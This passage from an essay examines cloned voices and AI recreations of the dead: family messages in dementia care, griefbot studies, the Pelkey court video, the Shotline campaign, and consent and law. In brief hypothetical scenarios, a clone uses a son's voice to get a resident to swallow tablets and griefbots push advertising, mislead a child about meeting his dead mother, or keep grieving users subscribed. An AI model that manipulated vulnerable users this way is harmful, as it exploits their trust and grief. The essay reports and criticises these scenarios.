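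This trial is the best evidence that a family message can calm someone, because patients were assigned to groups at random and the comparison group watched a nature video, which controlled for the distraction of watching a screen. But the patients who got the family message saw a face as well as heard a voice, and a nature video does not control for having a person talk to you. A stranger's video message would have been a fairer comparison. The researchers measured agitation up to half an hour after the video, so the trial doesn't show whether repeated messages would shorten or prevent delirium.

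A relative's voice might also help people who forget their tablets, which was the aim of the KinVoices reminders. However, the smoke alarm trials suggest that a stranger's clear instruction might work equally well. Refusing medication is harder to change and may have a good cause. For example, a resident may spit out a tablet because it is painful to swallow.

Less resistance is therefore not always an improvement. Backhouse and colleagues list pain, hunger and thirst among the causes of refusal, and Ahmed and colleagues describe a trial in Taiwan in which teaching staff to recognise and treat pain reduced disruptive vocalisation. A daughter's voice might also quieten a resident in pain without anyone finding the cause, and both treatments would look successful in a trial that measured only vocalisation.

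### Comfort and honesty in dementia care

A woman with dementia who hears her son on a tape may believe that he has phoned. Whether carers should encourage that belief is part of an older argument about how far to go along with what people with dementia wrongly believe.

The case for comforting a person with dementia, rather than correcting her, starts with the distress the truth can cause. If she asks for her husband and a nurse explains that he is dead, she may grieve as though for the first time, forget, and ask again an hour later. Systematic correction also has a poor record of reducing distress. *The Hyperactivity–Impulsivity–Irritiability–Disinhibition–Aggression–Agitation Domain in Alzheimer’s Disease* reviews "reality orientation", in which carers regularly repeat facts such as the date. Randomised trials found mild, short-lived improvements in thinking but no significant reduction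 in behavioural symptoms overall, and in some cases mechanical repetition made people more agitated.

*Alzheimer's disease*, an article on the illness and its ethics, reports that the psychologist Sven Lind goes further and recommends designing illusory worlds around a person's life history. On this view, a convincing fake call from a son could be a kindness. If the resident is calmer and can no longer use the truth to make decisions, the deception seems to do her very little harm.

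However, the article argues that even people with advanced dementia often still sense whether the person speaking to them is authentic. A voice that sounds like a resident's son but doesn't respond as he would could therefore frighten her instead of soothing her. She might also come to distrust the staff, whose care depends heavily on her trust. If a tape stops her calling for her son, her family and the nursing home also lose one of the signs that he ought to visit.

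Carers can be honest without repeatedly correcting people. In the gerontologist Naomi Feil's validation method, carers respond to the feeling behind what someone says. When a resident asks for a dead husband, for example, a nurse might ask what he was like. Carers can also use relatives' voices honestly. *Alzheimer's disease* notes that the medical ethicist Maartje Schermer included a cassette of relatives speaking calmly in an approach based on reality. A nurse can say "Here's a message from your son" before pressing play, even if the resident soon forgets the introduction.

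The trials somewhat weaken the case for deception, because they suggest that residents can get much of the comfort without being deceived. Music did about as well as the family tapes, and even a stranger reading about gardening helped. A home could reasonably try these first, then a family message that staff introduce honestly. ARIIA's *Simulated Presence Therapy* (2022), guidance for Australian care providers, advises using the therapy cautiously, perhaps under a trained practitioner, until more is known about its harms. The case for deception is much stronger for the few residents who settle only when they think their son is on the phone.

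Cloned speech is a more serious deception than a recording. The son really did say the recorded words to his mother, and she is mistaken only about when and where. If she asks a clone when he is coming and it answers "at five o'clock", she has a promise that her son didn't make and may not know about. If it then tells her to swallow her tablets, it goes beyond comforting her and uses her trust in her son to get her to take them, when he isn't there to ask why she doesn't want to.

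## What does the voice of a dead person do to the bereaved?

Unlike a living son, a dead person can't correct a promise, or anything else, that a clone makes in their name. Griefbots raise this problem constantly because they produce new words. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) distinguishes them on this basis from memorials such as a preserved social media page.

A griefbot uses a language model to write replies in a dead person's style, based on whatever the mourner can supply, such as old messages, recordings or just a description. Some services show the replies as text, while others speak them in a cloned voice or add a moving face. Spitale and Germani (2025), in *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, report prices from a few dollars for a text chat to thousands for a custom video avatar. Many of these conversations are therefore text only, including most of those that researchers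 have studied, so there is very little evidence on what a dead person's voice adds.

### Continuing bonds

Early theorists of grief, such as John Bowlby and Elisabeth Kübler-Ross, often described it as a series of stages that a person must pass through to recover, according to *That Is What We Have Left of Her*, a Norwegian study of parents who had lost a baby. In 1996, Klass, Silverman and Nickman argued instead that many people keep an inner relationship with someone who has died, known as a *continuing bond*, and that this can be a healthy part of grief. A widow who asks herself what her husband would have said about the new neighbours has a continuing bond with him. Spitale and Germani cite an estimate that nearly 96% of people maintain such a bond, for example through dreams or by talking at a graveside.

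Nearly everyone who is bereaved keeps some bond with the dead person, so the bond is unlikely to be a disorder, but it may not help everyone. Hopf, Eckstein and colleagues (2022), in *Still With Me?*, surveyed 364 bereaved Germans and distinguished two kinds of bond. In an internalised bond, the dead person remains a source of security in the mourner's mind. An externalised bond involves illusions or hallucinations of the person. Both kinds were strongly associated with complicated grief, meaning grief that stays intense and disabling, and also with personal growth after the loss. These correlations don't show what effect the bond itself has, because people who were closest to the dead person may have stronger bonds, more grief and more growth.

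*Bereaved Individuals Attempts to Explain Their Unexplainable Experiences* adds that continuing bonds can help people cope if they have accepted that the loss is permanent. The evidence for benefits comes largely from interviews. Goodall, Krysinska and Andriessen (2022), in *Continuing Bonds after Loss by Suicide*, found 15 studies of people bereaved by suicide, who reported mostly positive experiences of such bonds. Only two were quantitative, and both were of poor quality.

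A griefbot doesn't fit neatly into either of Hopf's categories. The widow who imagines her husband's opinion supplies both sides of the conversation from what she knows of him. With a griefbot, the answer comes from outside her, as a hallucinated answer seems to, but she knows a program is producing it. The theory is a good reason not to treat her as ill for using a griefbot, but it doesn't show whether using one will help her.

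### Sixteen conversations in Colorado

For *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Jack Manning, Jed Brubaker and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder recruited 16 bereaved people aged 22 to 50. Each spent about 20 minutes with each of two AI versions of someone they had lost, in random order. One wrote in the first person, as if it were the dead person, and the other wrote about them in the third person, like a family archivist.

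The participants typed into the chat window of a Zoom call and read the replies there, without hearing a simulated voice. A researcher passed their messages to GPT-4, checked the replies and pasted them back, which took 60 to 90 seconds each time. One participant exclaimed at hearing something "in her voice", but must have meant the phrasing. GPT-4's only information about the dead person was what the participant had told the researchers.

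Most participants preferred the first-person version, which felt more immediate. *If you could chat with an AI ghost*, CU Boulder's own account, says they did so "across the board", but the paper describes exceptions. A woman who had lost her mother preferred the third-person version because the first-person one was "almost too real". Another participant thought the third-person version was more like her grandmother, who used to talk at people without listening.

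Many participants also spoke to the third-person version as though it were the dead person, calling it "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it had introduced itself. No one treated the first-person version as someone other than the dead person. Participants may have known perfectly well what they were talking to. One man who addressed the chatbot as his grandfather asked what he would say "if you were here", and another participant explained that they didn't see it as a person but still said "you", as people do at gravesides. The finding suggests that a designer can't keep mourners at a distance just by changing the pronouns.

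Small errors of style mattered more to them than errors of fact. One man could not get back into the conversation after his stepfather's griefbot used a greeting his stepfather would never have used. Kuch and colleagues similarly suggested that people notice wrong details in a cloned voice when they know the speaker well.

CU Boulder reports that all 16 participants said they would use the technology again, but this is less impressive because the researchers only recruited people who were willing to talk to an AI version of someone they had lost. A facilitator stayed on the call throughout, and the operator could stop a harmful reply before anyone saw it. Ten participants chose a grandparent, none chose a partner or a child, and only two had lost the person within the past year.

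The study is good evidence that a text griefbot can move and comfort some willing people in one supervised session. It doesn't show how often a griefbot would upset people, or how it would affect a recent widower who used it alone every night. The individual stories also need some caution. In the paper's list of participants, the woman with the most moving account of closure had lost her grandmother, but elsewhere the paper refers to her mother and her sister.

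### Comfort and closure

That woman said she was getting the closure she had "needed so bad". Another recalled that her grandmother had once promised to visit her after death, and thanked the griefbot for keeping the promise. These reactions came within minutes, and the researchers didn't check later whether the feeling lasted.

*Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026) provides better evidence on longer use, from interviews with 26 people in China who had used a griefbot for between one month and two years. Seventeen had used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, sometimes along with other software. A few had put considerable effort into cloning the dead person's voice from recordings. Most participants said the conversations gave them emotional relief.

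One woman had felt guilty for thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She called the AI version of her grandmother and felt forgiven. She told the interviewers that she knew it wasn't real and that it still made her feel much better. One could object that nobody forgave her, because a language model had only produced the kind of thing a forgiving grandmother might say. Spitale and Germani compare such conversations to writing letters to the dead, which many people find healing. On this view, the comfort doesn't depend on a false belief, so it isn't the product of deception.

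Neither study had a comparison group of mourners who wrote letters or talked to a friend instead. Some of Li and Lan's participants turned to a griefbot because friends had been dismissive, and they might have got as much from a friend who listened. Li and Lan also interviewed only people who had used a griefbot for at least a month, so they missed anyone who found the experience horrible and quit in the first week.

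### Dependence and prolonged grief

Nora Lindemann, a technology ethicist at Osnabrück University, fears that people with griefbots won't have to adjust to a world without the person who died. Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Chat With an A.I. ‘Ghost’ of a Deceased Loved One?* quotes her as saying they could live in a "somewhat pretend, in-between stage". Some participants in both studies shared the worry. A man in Colorado doubted he would like who he would become if he always used the technology. A woman in China called her griefbot a crutch that made her feel as if her grandmother were beside her.

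Spitale and Germani describe a hopeful possibility, in which a griefbot is a temporary support that helps mourners face their loss in small amounts and say goodbye gradually. Many of Li and Lan's participants did limit their use, because they noticed when the griefbot began to replace living people. Mistakes by the software, such as an illogical answer or a wrong memory, often reminded them. Better griefbots may therefore be harder to stop using, because they will give fewer such reminders. A convincing voice might have the same effect, though nobody seems to have tested it.

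The participants in Colorado worried more about their relatives than about themselves. One woman thought her brother, who was still asking how their grandmother could have done this to him, might become addicted to looking for an answer. She may have been right, since he was struggling more than she was. But people also tend to think others are more easily influenced than they are themselves, so these fears are weak evidence about who is at risk.

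No one knows yet whether griefbots prolong grief. To find out, researchers would have to follow similar mourners with and without griefbots for a year or more, measuring their grief along the way. Comparing people who choose to use griefbots with people who don't would not be enough, because those who are suffering most may use them most. Fang and colleagues had the same problem with heavy chatbot users. Lindemann argues that companies should have to show that griefbots are safe and effective before people use them widely, as with an experimental treatment. That would not stop people from asking a general-purpose chatbot to play someone who has died, as most of Li and Lan's participants did.

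Children may be at greater risk because they can find it hard to grasp that death is final. Spitale and Germani worry that a young child who can talk to an AI parent might insist that the parent is still alive. Manning, who lost his sister when he was 11, told CU Boulder it was "a very scary thought" that a chatbot might have answered him as his sister late at night, with nobody supervising. Neither study provides evidence on children.

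### Altered memories

Mourners can also confuse a griefbot's inventions with their own memories. One of Li and Lan's participants showed an old photograph to the AI version of her grandmother. It replied that the day had been windy and that the participant had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it around her grandmother's neck. The woman had no memory of this, and wondered whether she had forgotten it or the software had made it up. She had cloned her grandmother's voice, but she seems to have read this story rather than heard it, so her uncertainty can't be attributed to the voice.

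The same thing could easily have happened in Colorado. Participants often asked about things they had forgotten or never known about the dead person. The model had only the participants' descriptions, so any new detail it gave them was a guess.

Griefbots can also change memories. Users decide what to put in, and the software keeps repeating it, so those memories grow stronger while others fade. One woman said she was gradually forgetting how stern her father had been because she didn't want him to become like that. Another left out anything her family would be ashamed of.

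The usual reply is that people reshape their memories of the dead anyway. In *‘The Dead Have Never Been This Talkative’*, Pillay quotes someone whose grandfather used to yell at his wife all the time but became "the most wonderful man in the world" once he was dead. This reply is a fair answer to the complaint about idealised memories, but a much weaker one to the complaint about the scarf. If a family forgets a man's temper, an aunt can remind them of it. The scarf story adds an event that may never have happened, and the only other person who would know may be dead.

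Li and Lan could not tell how often such stories turn into false memories, because they asked people about their memories but had no record of what they remembered before. The woman with the scarf was still suspicious. But Li and Lan cite other research in which AI-edited images and videos did implant false memories, so the danger is plausible. A story in a grandmother's own voice might be more convincing than the same story on a screen, particularly if the voice also brings back real memories.

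### Taking advice from the dead

Spitale and Germani also warn that mourners might make life decisions "because my AI mom said so". Their warning is the closest the literature on grief comes to addressing whether mourners do what the AI tells them. One participant in Colorado told the AI version of his grandfather that he didn't know if he was on the right path, and asked what his grandfather would tell him. When the AI answered, he said it sounded like his grandfather.

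The researchers didn't look into whether people like him act on the advice, or whether they would act on the same advice from an ordinary chatbot. Some users correct their griefbots, which suggests that some would also resist their advice. When one woman's AI father spoke in the wrong way, she told him, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." But another participant put his AI uncle's memory lapses down to old age, and bad advice could be excused in the same way.

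### Speaking to a court

Families have also used AI versions of the dead to address people who never knew them. In 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, an Army veteran, in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona. At the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI version of him spoke to the court. According to WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot*, the video was played after ten people had spoken in Pelkey's support, and it opened with a statement that this was a version of Pelkey recreated through AI from his picture and voice profile.

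The avatar told Horcasitas that they "probably could have been friends" in another life, and said it believed in forgiveness. ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* reports that Judge Todd Lang told the family "I love that AI" and called the forgiveness genuine. He sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years, a year more than prosecutors had asked for.

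On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence because the judge had relied on the video, which was not reliable. The court thought the video carried "undue emotional weight", according to Gault's *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (2026). The state and the family had argued that it was clearly the sister's work and no different from other videos shown at sentencings, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). Wales told Gault that her brother's sentiment does not change.

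Wales may well have known what her brother would have felt. But the avatar, after disclosing that it was an AI, told the court that it was "a true representation" of who he was, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the opinion. If Wales had said in her own voice that she thought her brother would forgive his killer, the judge would have known he was hearing a sister's opinion.

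The case doesn't prove that a dead man's voice can sway a judge. Pelkey's avatar spoke of forgiveness and the judge gave a harsh sentence, so he can hardly have been acting on that message. If the video influenced the sentence, it more likely did so by making Pelkey seem more real and his death more terrible. *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025) reports that the judge had also received nearly 50 written statements. The appeals court could find that he relied on the video, but nobody can know what sentence he would have given without it.

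In *Balancing Emotional Scales*, Kahhale, Hackel and Zaki analysed 918,152 sentencing observations and found that introducing victim impact statements did not change sentences for violent crimes. This average result could hide cases in which a statement mattered a great deal, and an ordinary statement may affect a judge less than a talking image of the victim would.

### Speaking to Congress

Joaquin Oliver died in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. His parents, Manuel and Patricia Oliver, who campaign for tougher gun laws, had an AI version of him made and at first used it privately to hear his voice again, according to Spitale and Germani. In July 2025 the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed it. Manuel Oliver called it "just another advocacy tool" in the NPR story *AI 'deadbots' are persuasive* (Michigan Public).

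By then, people could already use his voice to call politicians. In February 2024, the Olivers' group, Change the Ref, and March For Our Lives launched the Shotline, a website for sending AI-generated messages to congressional offices. It began with the voices of six people killed by guns, according to Michigan Public's *Gun violence killed them* (2024). Oliver's message disclosed that his parents had used AI to recreate his voice. Another used the voice of Uziyah Garcia, a ten-year-old who died in the Uvalde school shooting.

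Politicians heard from the victims' families and other campaigners, although David Hogg, a co-founder of March For Our Lives, said they would now "hear directly from the victims". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that the families supplied the recordings and suggested changes to each voice's tone and pattern. Parents probably know better than anyone what their child would have thought, but a ten-year-old had no position on gun legislation for a clone to reproduce.

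Supporters had sent more than 160,000 calls to Congress by September 2024, according to Texas Public Radio's *More than 160,000 calls made to Congress using the AI-generated voices* (2024). This shows that the voices motivated people who already wanted stricter gun laws, or at least that the website made it easy for them to act. We can't tell from the number of calls whether any lawmaker listened to a whole message or voted differently because of it.

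The Pelkey and Oliver cases also provide little evidence about loved voices, because the listeners were not attached to the speakers. The judge had never met Pelkey. Joaquin Oliver's clone is a loved voice only to his family and friends. To a congressional aide, it is the voice of a young stranger, and any power it has comes from knowing that he was killed.

### Do such appeals persuade?

Hang Lu and Haoran Chu studied "deepfake resurrection" videos, in which AI versions of the dead speak about drunk driving or domestic violence. According to the University of Florida's *Chris Chu Co-Authors Research Papers on Deepfake Narratives*, viewers' responses depended on how realistic the video seemed and how much compassion and surprise they felt. This does not establish that a deepfake of a victim is more persuasive than an actor telling the same story.

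*Resurrecting Historical Figures* made a more direct comparison by giving 813 people the first-person life story of Albert Einstein or Marie Curie. Some watched a deepfake video and others read the same words. The readers became significantly more absorbed in the story, although researchers often assume that video is more powerful. The deepfake's flaws may have distracted viewers, or readers may have imagined a more convincing person than the software could produce. But hardly anyone alive knows what Curie sounded like, and neither scientist asked the audience to do anything, so a son could respond very differently to his dead mother's voice.

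Campaigners have already used AI to recreate dead people, although the evidence about its effects is not yet firm. In 2021 an Israeli campaign called "Listen to My Voice" had AI versions of women murdered by their partners tell the stories of their abuse. *The Ethical Implications of Prosocial Synthetic Resuscitation* analyses comments about the campaign. These can show whether viewers found it moving or offensive, but not whether it made women in danger more likely to seek help.

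A better test would compare three versions of the same script, spoken by a clone of the victim's voice, by an actor and by a relative speaking as themselves. Researchers would tell listeners which one they were hearing and record whether they donated or signed a petition. If the relative did as well as the clone, campaigners could avoid putting words in a dead person's mouth without losing support.

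### Advertising through a dead relative

A company could use the same emotional pull for its own ends. Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, of the University of Cambridge, explored the danger through three invented companies in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024). In the first scenario, a woman creates a griefbot of her grandmother and finds it comforting. When her free premium trial ends, the griefbot starts including advertisements, such as suggesting in her grandmother's voice that she order from a food delivery service.

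The second company provides a griefbot that a dying mother leaves for her eight-year-old son. It helps him at first but then starts to suggest that he will soon meet her in person. In the third scenario, an elderly parent secretly buys a 20-year subscription as a gift to the family. One adult child ignores the griefbot and gets a stream of messages from it. Another talks to it, becomes exhausted and feels guilty about wanting it to stop, but the parent's contract prevents the family from switching it off.

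These thought experiments show how a harm could come about, but not how likely it is. So far, no company appears to have advertised through a simulated relative. Advertisers have used dead celebrities for decades. A 1997 commercial, for example, showed Fred Astaire with a Dirt Devil vacuum cleaner ten years after his death. But viewers had no private relationship with Astaire, and the commercial couldn't reply to them.

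The companies that NPR spoke to said the idea repelled them. Alex Quinn, who runs the parent company of StoryFile, asked why he would want his grandmother to say anything inauthentic. But he was "absolutely interested" in other ways to make money from advertisers, such as interrupting conversations with commercial breaks or having the avatar find out what the user likes. The avatar might, for example, ask about their favourite athlete and which jerseys might interest them.

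An avatar that asks such questions could be more harmful than one that recommends a delivery service, because the user is less likely to notice. A grandmother who promotes an app sounds out of character, and the participants in Colorado lost interest over much smaller slips, but grandmothers do ask about sport. The user would tell the avatar things they might not tell a company, and could later see advertisements elsewhere without connecting them to the conversation. King's College London researchers who tried several griefbots say these services already harvest emotional and biometric data to keep people engaged.

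A company may have a reason to take advantage of grief even if its griefbot carries no advertisements. HereAfter AI and Project December charge a subscription or an upfront fee, and a company that depends on subscriptions earns more from a customer who never feels ready to stop. Li and Lan's participants often kept their conversations private, so a friend might not know to ask about them. A company could lower the risk by making the service easy to pause or end, and by never having the griefbot plead with users to stay.

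## Whose consent does a borrowed voice need?

A borrowed voice can need consent from its owner, from the listener, and from others with a claim, such as relatives, whoever runs the estate, and anyone whose private messages went into the system. A woman who signs up for a griefbot of her dead mother has agreed to use it, but her mother may never have agreed to be copied, and her brother may first hear the clone at a family dinner without having agreed to listen. The groups can overlap. If a man clones his own voice for his wife to hear after he dies, she is both a relative and the listener.

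Each of them may also agree to one thing and not another. The table sets out what a full consent would have to cover.

| | The voice's owner | Family, estate and others | The listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the clone | Whether anyone may copy the voice, and from which recordings | Whether calls and messages they shared may go into it | Whether they want to hear this voice at all |
| Its uses | Who may hear it, and whether anyone may profit | Whether it may leave the family | When it may speak to them, and whether it may give advice |
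| Its new words | Which subjects it may discuss | Whether it may talk about them | That software wrote words the owner never said |
| Later changes | Whether a new model, company or heir may take it over | Who controls it after the owner dies | Whether they still agree once it behaves differently |
| Withdrawal | How to delete it, and whether that wish binds others | How to object, and who decides | How to pause or leave without losing the original recordings |

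New words are the hardest of these to agree to in advance. A grandmother who records a bedtime story knows every word her grandson will hear, but if she lets a company clone her voice, she can't know what the clone will say. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026), a study that used voices cloned from existing collections of recordings, acknowledges that a licence for the recordings is not necessarily consent to new utterances. The researchers had not asked the speakers, so they limited the cloned audio to approved non-commercial research and let speakers or their representatives request its removal.

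AI versions of dead experts make the difficulty plainer. *His Name, Their Judgment* (2026) points out that each new question may need an answer beyond anything the person recorded. If a clone of a dead doctor gives an opinion on a drug that came out after she died, somebody or something else has decided what she would have thought, yet listeners hear it in her voice. Kuch and colleagues want owners to be able to track, update and withdraw their consent, which only a living owner can do.

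### Why a voice matters to its owner

Some speakers might object to a clone of their voice even if a company paid them fairly and prevented every fraud. Leuenberger (2025) argues in *The Role of the Voice for Identity and Implications for Voice Cloning* that the voice connects with several dimensions of a person's identity and that cloning can affect them, a risk that Berkowitz and Sweeney had also raised. Lawmakers should therefore consider effects on identity as well as lost income and crime.

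The experience of Jules Rodriguez, who has ALS, fits her argument. He felt he had come back to himself when he heard his cloned voice. If people can regain part of who they are by hearing their own voice, a stranger who uses that voice without asking may be taking more than property.

This is a good reason to ask the owner, but it doesn't show how far the owner's control should reach. 4TU.Ethics and Technology's *Voice Alienability in the Age of AI* (2025) recounts that OpenAI reportedly asked the actress Scarlett Johansson to voice ChatGPT, and she declined. The company then released a voice that sounded very much like hers. It said it had hired a different actor, but withdrew the voice after she took legal action.

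According to OpenAI, that actor had agreed to the use of her own voice. If Johansson could veto every voice that resembled hers, she could stop another woman from earning a living with her natural voice. Johansson's objection is much stronger if the company chose the actor because listeners would think of Johansson, since it would then have been exploiting Johansson's identity even though the voice belonged to someone else.

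Blended voices make consent even harder. In the VoiceMorph study, people stopped recognising a clone as their own when their voice still made up about 65% of the blend, and people can hardly object to a use of their voice that they can't recognise.

### Mutual consent

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose a principle of *mutual consent*, under which both the dead person and the listener should have agreed to a griefbot. The listener should agree explicitly before the service makes any contact.

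Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska invented a case in which a parent secretly prepays for 20 years of a griefbot of himself. His consent isn't enough, because his children never agreed to hear from him. The psychologist Elaine Kasket has described this kind of experience as being stalked by the dead. To prevent it, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would keep griefbots off social media, except those of historical public figures, so that nobody comes across a dead relative by accident. They would also let listeners leave whenever they liked and have the company retire a griefbot after a long period without use.

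The proposal is much stricter about the listener than about the owner. The philosophers Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi, who study the industry, wanted to ban services from recreating users' family and friends. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska think a ban is not feasible, partly because companies would struggle to verify that the dead person had consented. They suggest that the service should instead prompt customers with questions, such as whether the person ever talked about how they would like to be remembered. Spitale and Germani read the proposal as requiring at least the next of kin's permission, but a prompt is weaker than that because a customer can answer "no, never" and still continue.

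A company can verify a living speaker's consent quite easily. *Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish speech system with two levels of voice cloning. For a professional clone, the speaker reads a text live and software checks that the voice matches the recordings. For an instant clone, the user only has to state that the speaker agreed, which according to the paper is the only safeguard against misuse.

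If every company insisted on a live reading, nobody could have a griefbot of someone who died without arranging it. Whether that restriction is justified depends partly on whether cloning a dead person's voice can wrong them.

### Can the dead be wronged?

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because it is absent while we exist and we no longer exist once it comes. On this view, a clone that makes a dead woman say something shameful may hurt her children, but it cannot hurt her, because she no longer exists.

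One reply is that people can suffer harms they never feel. Thomas Nagel argued that someone whose friends betray him behind his back is worse off even if he never finds out. George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg extended this to the dead by arguing that the victim is the person as they were when alive. Suppose a woman spent her life campaigning for peace, and after her death someone uses a clone of her voice to recruit soldiers. On their view, this harms the woman who campaigned because it defeats something she lived for.

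That seems to require a later event to change the past. Pitcher answered that the later event only makes something true of the past. For example, if the world ended during the next president's term, that would make it true now that the current president is the second-to-last, but it wouldn't cause anything to happen in the past.

Not every fulfilled wish makes your life go better, though. In Derek Parfit's example, you meet a stranger on a train and hope she recovers from an illness. If she recovers years later and you never hear of it, your life has not gone better. But what people do with your voice is much more closely connected to your life than a stranger's health is, so the objection has less force here.

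Ernest Partridge took a middle position. He denied that the dead have interests, but thought the living have good reason to keep up the practice of respecting the wishes of the dead, because everyone wants their own wishes respected after they die. This could explain why we honour wills even if ignoring one harms nobody.

Öhman and Floridi appeal to dignity instead. Drawing on museums' rules for human remains, they treat a person's data as something like a corpse, which nobody may use solely for profit. An advantage of this approach is that it covers people who left no instructions. Critics of dignity as a legal and medical concept say it is too vague to apply, and it does leave open whether a daughter who privately talks to a clone of her mother's voice is showing disrespect or love.

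These positions mostly agree about someone who said "don't clone me". Even a follower of Epicurus can ignore the dead woman's interests and still want people to keep their promises to the dying. The positions differ on someone who never considered the question, which includes nearly everyone who died before the technology existed. Index on Censorship's *Do the dead have free expression* (2025) gives two such cases: Joaquin Oliver, whose parents used an AI version of his voice to campaign for gun control, and the daughter of the founder of the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group in Sri Lanka. In 2024, more than a decade after her death, a deepfake video showed her urging Tamils to fight for freedom.

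If a person never said whether their voice could be used, that silence is neither consent nor refusal, so the best guide is what they cared about. Having a clone of a grandmother's voice read out her own recipes requires little evidence that she would have agreed, because she wrote them, but having it call people to arms requires a great deal.

### What companies tell the public about consent

In *Beloved Afterlives*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined what 93 products disclose about consent: 29 services that recreate dead people, 24 static memorials, 17 pet memorial services, and 23 persona, companion or media tools that people could use to imitate someone. They read websites, policies and app-store listings. They called information "thin" if it was missing, ambiguous or too generic for an outsider to follow.

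There was little information about consent or authority for 82 of the 93 systems, about how to object for 82, and about deleting or exporting material for 77. For 53 systems, the only assurance that the represented person had agreed, or that the user had the right to create the imitation, was the uploader's word. Another 12 left this unclear. Only 14 emphasised having people record or create their own representation before death, while 11 described an identity check and three relied on a business contract.

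It was usually easier to find out how to create a representation than how to challenge one. Fifty-two systems offered a general reporting process, 12 gave only an email address, and 18 had no visible way to report a problem. Eleven had a clearer process for impersonation or takedown requests.

One person did the main coding, and another coder might have set a different threshold for "thin". Shi and DiFranzo had low confidence in 20 of the records. Without those, consent information was thin for 64 of 73 systems (88%), the same share as before. The doubtful records therefore don't explain the result, but this check doesn't replace a second coder.

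The researchers also read only public pages, mostly in English. They didn't open accounts, upload recordings or ask anyone to delete anything, so a company that checks consent carefully after sign-up could still have a poor result. But a sister who never signs up can't see those checks either, so she has to rely on the public pages to find out how to object.

The figure of 82 reflects both missing permission from the dead and whether a company explained what happens when relatives disagree. It also includes static memorials, which produce no new speech, and pets, which could never have consented. Information was thin for 27 of the 29 griefbots, the services that recreate dead people. That number comes from subtracting the 24 static memorials, all of which had thin information, from the 51 of 53 human systems that did. The audit does not separate griefbots that clone voices from those that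 only write text.

The pet services are a useful example because they raise only the claims of living people. If two people looked after a dog and one makes it "speak", the other may be happy to share photographs but hate the messages. None of the 17 services explained how it would handle such a dispute.

### Four cases

An uploader's word can mean many things, so Shi and DiFranzo also compared four well-known cases. One was the Dadbot, which James Vlahos built after his father, John, received a terminal diagnosis. John gave about twelve hour-long interviews, which filled roughly 200 pages of transcript. The program matched users' questions to branches James had written and to stories, jokes and songs, some in edited recordings of John. It could respond awkwardly or not at all, but these limits helped users see where John's own contribution ended. John had clearly taken part, though there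 seems to be no public record of what should happen if the family later disagreed.

Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer, also helped make an AI version of himself. He recorded 300 phrases for the company Eternos and answered questions about his life. Unlike the Dadbot, the system uses language models to give new answers in his voice, so his family can't always tell what he said from what the software inferred. According to a German newspaper, the system would belong to his wife, who could delete it. But it depends on a company and on models that may change after his death.

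Joshua Barbeau used Project December to imitate his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, eight years after she died. He supplied old texts and Facebook messages, and the system replied only in writing. Few people could have judged better whether the replies sounded like her, but that didn't give him her permission to imitate her, and there is no public record that she gave it.

In March 2024, strangers made videos of the dead Chinese singer and actor Qiao Renliang, including one in which he greeted his fans. His father said that nobody had consulted the family and that he wanted the video removed. According to later reports, it was taken down, but Shi and DiFranzo could not confirm that it was gone everywhere.

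Bommer and John Vlahos consented, but no one has documented any consent from Pereira or Qiao. Bommer's case still leaves more questions open than the Dadbot does, because his clone can say things he never thought of. The Qiao videos differ from Barbeau's chats mainly in who encounters them. Barbeau could choose whether to open a website, while Qiao's parents had to deal with a video already circulating among his fans.

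### Keeping authority traceable

Shi and DiFranzo conclude that consent given at the start can't cover everything that happens later. A clone may get a new model, pass to an heir or spread online, and each change affects other people. They argue that anyone affected should still be able to trace who authorised what, an idea they call *relational authority*.

In practice, a company would record who created the clone, whether the person whose voice it copies took part, and what right the creator had to upload the material. It would label each reply as a recording, a retrieved passage or something the software inferred. This information would stay attached to any clip that left the app. Relatives and others affected could demand a review but would not have an automatic veto. The company would have to keep the disputed material, say who had authorised it and explain its decision. Users would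 have separate options to pause the clone, export their recordings, hand over control or delete everything.

This would have helped Qiao's father find out who made the video and where to complain. It would do less for Pereira, because even a perfect record of her griefbot might show only that nobody had asked for her consent.

The proposal also leaves the hardest family disputes to the company. If a son wants to keep his mother's clone and a daughter wants it deleted, the company can hear them both but must still decide. If it charges the son a monthly fee, it has a reason to side with him. An independent reviewer would be fairer and could pause the clone during the dispute. Nobody has yet tested whether any of these measures work.

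### What the law protects in late 2026

Lawmakers wrote most of the rules on cloned voices with performers and public deepfakes in mind, so they fit private griefbots badly.

California's AB 2602 covers contracts with living performers. It makes a clause unenforceable if three conditions all apply: the clause lets a digital replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate over it. The law reflects the principle that agreeing to cloning in general is not consenting to every use. Because it covers only contracts, it doesn't help someone whose cousin uploads an old voicemail to clone their voice.

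A companion law, AB 1836, requires the rights holder's permission before anyone uses a digital replica of a dead person in a film, recording or similar work, with exceptions for purposes such as news and satire. The protection lasts for 70 years after death, but it covers only people whose voice or likeness had commercial value when they died or gained it because of their death, which excludes most grandmothers. Even for a film star, the law protects the heirs' control more than the star's wishes, since the heirs can approve a performance the star would have hated.

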